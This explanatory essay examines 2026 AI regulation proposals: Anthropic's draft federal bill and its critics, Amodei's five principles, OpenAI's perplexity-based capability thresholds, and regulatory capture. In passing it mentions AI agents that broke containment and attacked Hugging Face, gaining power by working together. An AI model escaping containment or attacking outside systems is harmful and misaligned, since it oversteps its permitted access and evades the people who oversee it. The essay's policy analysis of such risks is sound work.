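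Nathan Calvin of Encode, quoted in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, found further obstacles. The department would have to show in detail why nothing less than a suspension would work, and the court would not defer to the department's judgement. The judge would also have to consider the harm to the developer, but the bill listed no considerations in favour of a suspension. Calvin thought passing the bill would leave people less protected than they are now.

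Anthropic replied that it had copied the 50-person and $1 billion thresholds from California's SB 53. The numbers match, but SB 53 uses them to define the risks a developer must plan for, so a lower threshold would mean more paperwork. Anthropic's draft uses them to define when the government may intervene, and it also requires the danger to be imminent. If a model were slowly becoming uncontrollable, the government might not be able to intervene until very late.

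In June, Amodei had named four areas for testing and possible blocking: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The draft also leaves automated research out of its grounds for blocking a model, though Anthropic's business plan depends on such research. The drafters may have reasoned that faster research is only a route to the other harms. But to stop it, a judge would have to find that one of those harms was already imminent.

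The bill would have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Bores argued that this broke a promise Anthropic made in June. The company had said Congress should preempt state law only with rules at least as strong as Anthropic's framework, and Bores said the draft was weaker. He is a particularly credible critic because Anthropic had helped fund a group on his side.

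Calvin also read the draft as preventing states from enforcing laws or court orders that suspend a model. Eight states suing OpenAI have asked for such an order, which would stop the company from testing more advanced models until it has adequate safeguards. If Calvin is right, Anthropic's bill could have protected OpenAI, its main competitor, from that order.

Under the draft, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock, of the think tank LawAI, objected that the government wouldn't license the evaluators. They could then compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audit. Even if Anthropic chose a strict audit, its rivals might not.

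Bullock was otherwise more favourable than Calvin. He called the bill "pretty reasonable" and noted that no other frontier developer had proposed as much. The bill was stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways, such as requiring continuous auditing and giving auditors better access to information. But it was weaker on emergency shutdowns and gave regulators almost no power to write new rules.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics within days. He said the draft was an early translation of the June framework and didn't contain everything the company wanted. The draft let a court halt a model's internal use as well as its release, and required developers to report a model that broke containment and reached outside systems. OpenAI would therefore have had to report the Hugging Face attack, even though the government might not have been able to block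 the model responsible. Cimino promised to make clearer that states would keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in shutting down models. He also said the bar for blocking a model must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power.

Anthropic had good reason to fear an unchecked power to block models. The administration punished the company in February, and in June it used export controls to keep two of the company's models suspended for nearly three weeks, according to *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* in The News International. Bullock accepts that someone who takes safety seriously might weaken the emergency powers if they didn't trust the president to use them responsibly.

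Anthropic's draft reduced the risk of political abuse mainly by making every intervention harder, including justified ones. A better safeguard would limit how long the government can act alone. For example, an agency could suspend a model for 14 days on an independent evaluator's written finding, but would need a judge's approval to extend the suspension. A company facing an unfair order would lose two weeks, but the agency could act in a real emergency without first winning in court.

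There was also a political case for compromise. Cimino said some members of Congress wouldn't pass any bill that left the states and federal government unconstrained. But Democrats, who have mostly resisted preemption, were about to win control of both chambers, and Mowshowitz objected on thezvi that Anthropic was offering weak terms just as its bargaining position was improving. His objection is strong if Anthropic wanted the strongest possible law. An early compromise was easier to defend if Anthropic wanted to pass something before the models became more dangerous, but only if it was better than the state laws it replaced.

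### What Amodei asked for in November

On 30 November Amodei proposed five principles for a federal law. Developers would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would publicly report serious incidents. They would have to undergo testing and accept embedded evaluators. The law would also make it compulsory to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help improve its successors, and a qualified agency could extend the wait.

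The fifth principle would tie the pace of AI to progress on safety. Prime's *Глава Anthropic предложил пять принципов* (2026), a Russian summary, describes two ways to do this. Congress could cap the computing power that companies use for AI research, or forbid models from passing certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. Amodei prefers the second option because a company could go faster by making its models safer, whereas a cap on computing power would slow everyone down.

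These proposals differ from the October draft on most of the points that critics attacked.

| | June framework and essay | October draft | November essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the government could block | Release | Release and internal use | Release, training and internal use |
| When it could do so | Unacceptable risk in any of four areas | Imminent danger of more than 50 deaths or severe injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Unacceptable risk to the public |
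| Who would test | A government agency or authorised private bodies | Registered evaluators whom developers could pay | Government agencies or licensed private bodies |
| State laws | Stay in force unless Congress passes a rigorous law | Give way on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting | Can go further "in most areas" |

Amodei now says that a federal law should "primarily be a floor", as quoted in thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He adds that obeying the law shouldn't protect a company from being sued for the harm it causes. This is a real concession, since compliance would otherwise be a useful legal defence for Anthropic.

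"Primarily" and "in most areas" still allow exceptions. The October draft also preempted only a few subjects, but they included nearly everything SB 53 and the RAISE Act require. An essay also commits Anthropic to less than a draft bill does, because lobbyists must give lawmakers exact wording. Anthropic could show that its position has changed by publishing a revised draft that lists every state power it would remove.

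### OpenAI's thresholds

In an essay published the same day, OpenAI proposed limits on superintelligence that developers could raise as safeguards and human capabilities improved. Its demand for sufficient safeguards at each threshold is close to Amodei's fifth principle, but OpenAI proposes a way to measure capability, while Amodei would give the requirement legal force.

The measure is perplexity, which OpenAI calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed shared measures of progress, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). To calculate perplexity, a tester gives the model a text and records the probability the model assigned to each successive piece. If the probabilities are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64. Because there are three pieces, the perplexity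 is the cube root of 64, or 4.

Perplexity has practical advantages as a common standard. It takes little compute to calculate, and scaling laws let a developer predict it fairly well before training, so a company could know in advance that its next model would cross a threshold.

But perplexity also depends on how a model divides the text. Suppose a rival's model gives the same passage the same overall probability, 1/64, but divides it into six shorter pieces. Its perplexity is the sixth root of 64, or 2, so it looks much more capable although it predicts the text equally well. Regulators could fix this by measuring perplexity per character. They would also have to keep the test passages secret, because a model that had seen them in training would score too well.

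A model can also become more dangerous without getting better at predicting text, which is a harder problem to solve. Reinforcement learning can teach it to carry out long plans, better tools can let it do more, and its developer can run a thousand copies together. The agents that attacked Hugging Face gained much of their power from working as a group. OpenAI accepts that developers should use other tests alongside perplexity, and those other tests would have to cover whole systems of agents.

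Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the essay doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen if a company didn't. Altman called the proposal a high-level idea whose details would "matter a lot", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*. The proposal doesn't bind anyone for now, but OpenAI has started publishing its own perplexity scores despite their commercial sensitivity. This gives rivals some information and makes a common measure easier to adopt.

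If Congress combined the two proposals, a law could set the first threshold, an agency could measure each new model, and a developer that passed the threshold without adequate safeguards could lose permission to keep training. Either company could support such a bill without waiting for the other.

In 2025 Hassabis favoured creating an international research centre like CERN, the European physics laboratory, and an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency that would look out for unsafe projects and set standards. A body with real powers would bind Google too, but governments would have to create it first, so the proposal has not required Google to change anything so far.

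Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September. They promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety. The accord has no legal force, though President Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei welcomed it but warned that a single company abandoning its voluntary commitments could endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Because nobody can enforce the accord, signing it did little to show that the companies will keep their promises.

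### Would the rules protect the largest companies?

Most of these proposals have drawn accusations of regulatory capture. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, complained that rules for companies with "armies of lawyers" would let the leaders shut out competitors, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The provisions differ greatly in whom they would burden.

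| Provision | Who would bear most of the cost | Effect on smaller rivals and open models |
|---|---|---|
| Testing, audits and risk reports | The largest developers | None for start-ups, but a heavy cost for a company that has just grown large enough to qualify |
| Waiting period before a model helps to build its successors | Developers at the frontier | Gives followers time to catch up |
| Capability thresholds | Whoever reaches them first | Gives followers time, until they reach the threshold too |
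| Power to withdraw a released model | The largest developers | Hard to apply to open models, because nobody can recall copies that people have downloaded |
| Security rules for model weights | The largest developers | Could prevent a large developer from publishing its weights at all |
| Chip export controls and limits on copying models | Chinese developers and chip makers | Weakens the companies behind many of the leading open models |
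| Overriding state laws | Nobody among the developers | Mostly relieves large companies, since the main state safety laws apply to them |

Anthropic's June framework would cover only developers of very large models who earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). A start-up like Le Pogam's would probably never have to comply. Lawfare noted that Amodei has repeatedly argued for sparing smaller companies. OpenAI's leaders similarly warned in 2023 against applying the strictest standards to technology far below superintelligence, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*.

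His complaint is stronger for a company about to qualify. If compliance cost a hypothetical $50 million a year, a company with $500 million in revenue would spend 10 per cent of it on compliance. Anthropic, at its third-quarter revenue pace, would spend less than 0.1 per cent. Lawmakers could reduce larger companies' advantage by phasing in the duties, or by funding the testing with a levy proportional to each developer's revenue.

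The waiting period and the capability thresholds would do little to protect a leading developer, because it would reach them first. The suspicion that rules would protect the leader is more reasonable where they affect open models and Chinese competitors. A large company that publishes its weights can't easily comply with a rule requiring it to protect them, so a badly written security rule could ban open models that no one has shown to be dangerous. A fairer law would apply the same risk test to open and closed models, and would require developers to protect a model's weights only if they planned to keep them secret or the model had failed the test. Export controls might be justified on national security grounds, but Anthropic would also gain from them commercially.

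The companies' record also suggests a different kind of capture from the one Le Pogam describes. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and sought relief from state laws, its president financed a committee with the same aim, and Anthropic drafted a bill that would have been hard to enforce against the company. These actions would have kept regulators away from the largest companies but wouldn't have kept competitors out. The more serious danger may be a weak federal law that replaces stronger state ones.

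Amodei replies that Anthropic has supported regulation even when people accused it of regulatory capture, and his support for the 2025 state laws is evidence of this. His critics still don't want him to design the rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that the race between companies is dangerous and that regulation can change it, but points out that Anthropic is currently winning it. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligence permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Amodei rejects a ban, which would cost his company far more than anything he has proposed.

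Independent supporters of regulation disagree about which state laws to protect. In *The path for federal frontier AI governance*, ARI would leave the states in charge of most AI policy, but could accept federal control of cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control once a strong national law was in force. Mowshowitz, by contrast, could accept federal preemption on matters such as deepfakes and content labels, but not on the most dangerous models. The Center for American Progress (2025) wants strong federal minimum standards that preserve state authority.

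ARI's position makes sense if the federal government is competent and willing to act, because one expert agency could test models better than fifty states could. Otherwise, Mowshowitz's position is safer. Congress could meet both concerns by keeping each state rule until its federal replacement has been in force for a year and an independent body has found the replacement at least as strict. A developer that wanted strong national rules would lose little from this, while one that mainly wanted to escape state rules would have a reason to oppose it.

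The next opportunity to check what developers want comes in January, when Democrats take control of the House and Senate, as Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Trump could still veto a bill, and Amodei's ideas have so far been poorly received outside Anthropic, according to Terry (2026) in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*. But a bill with a real chance of passing would force the companies to say which clauses they want removed.
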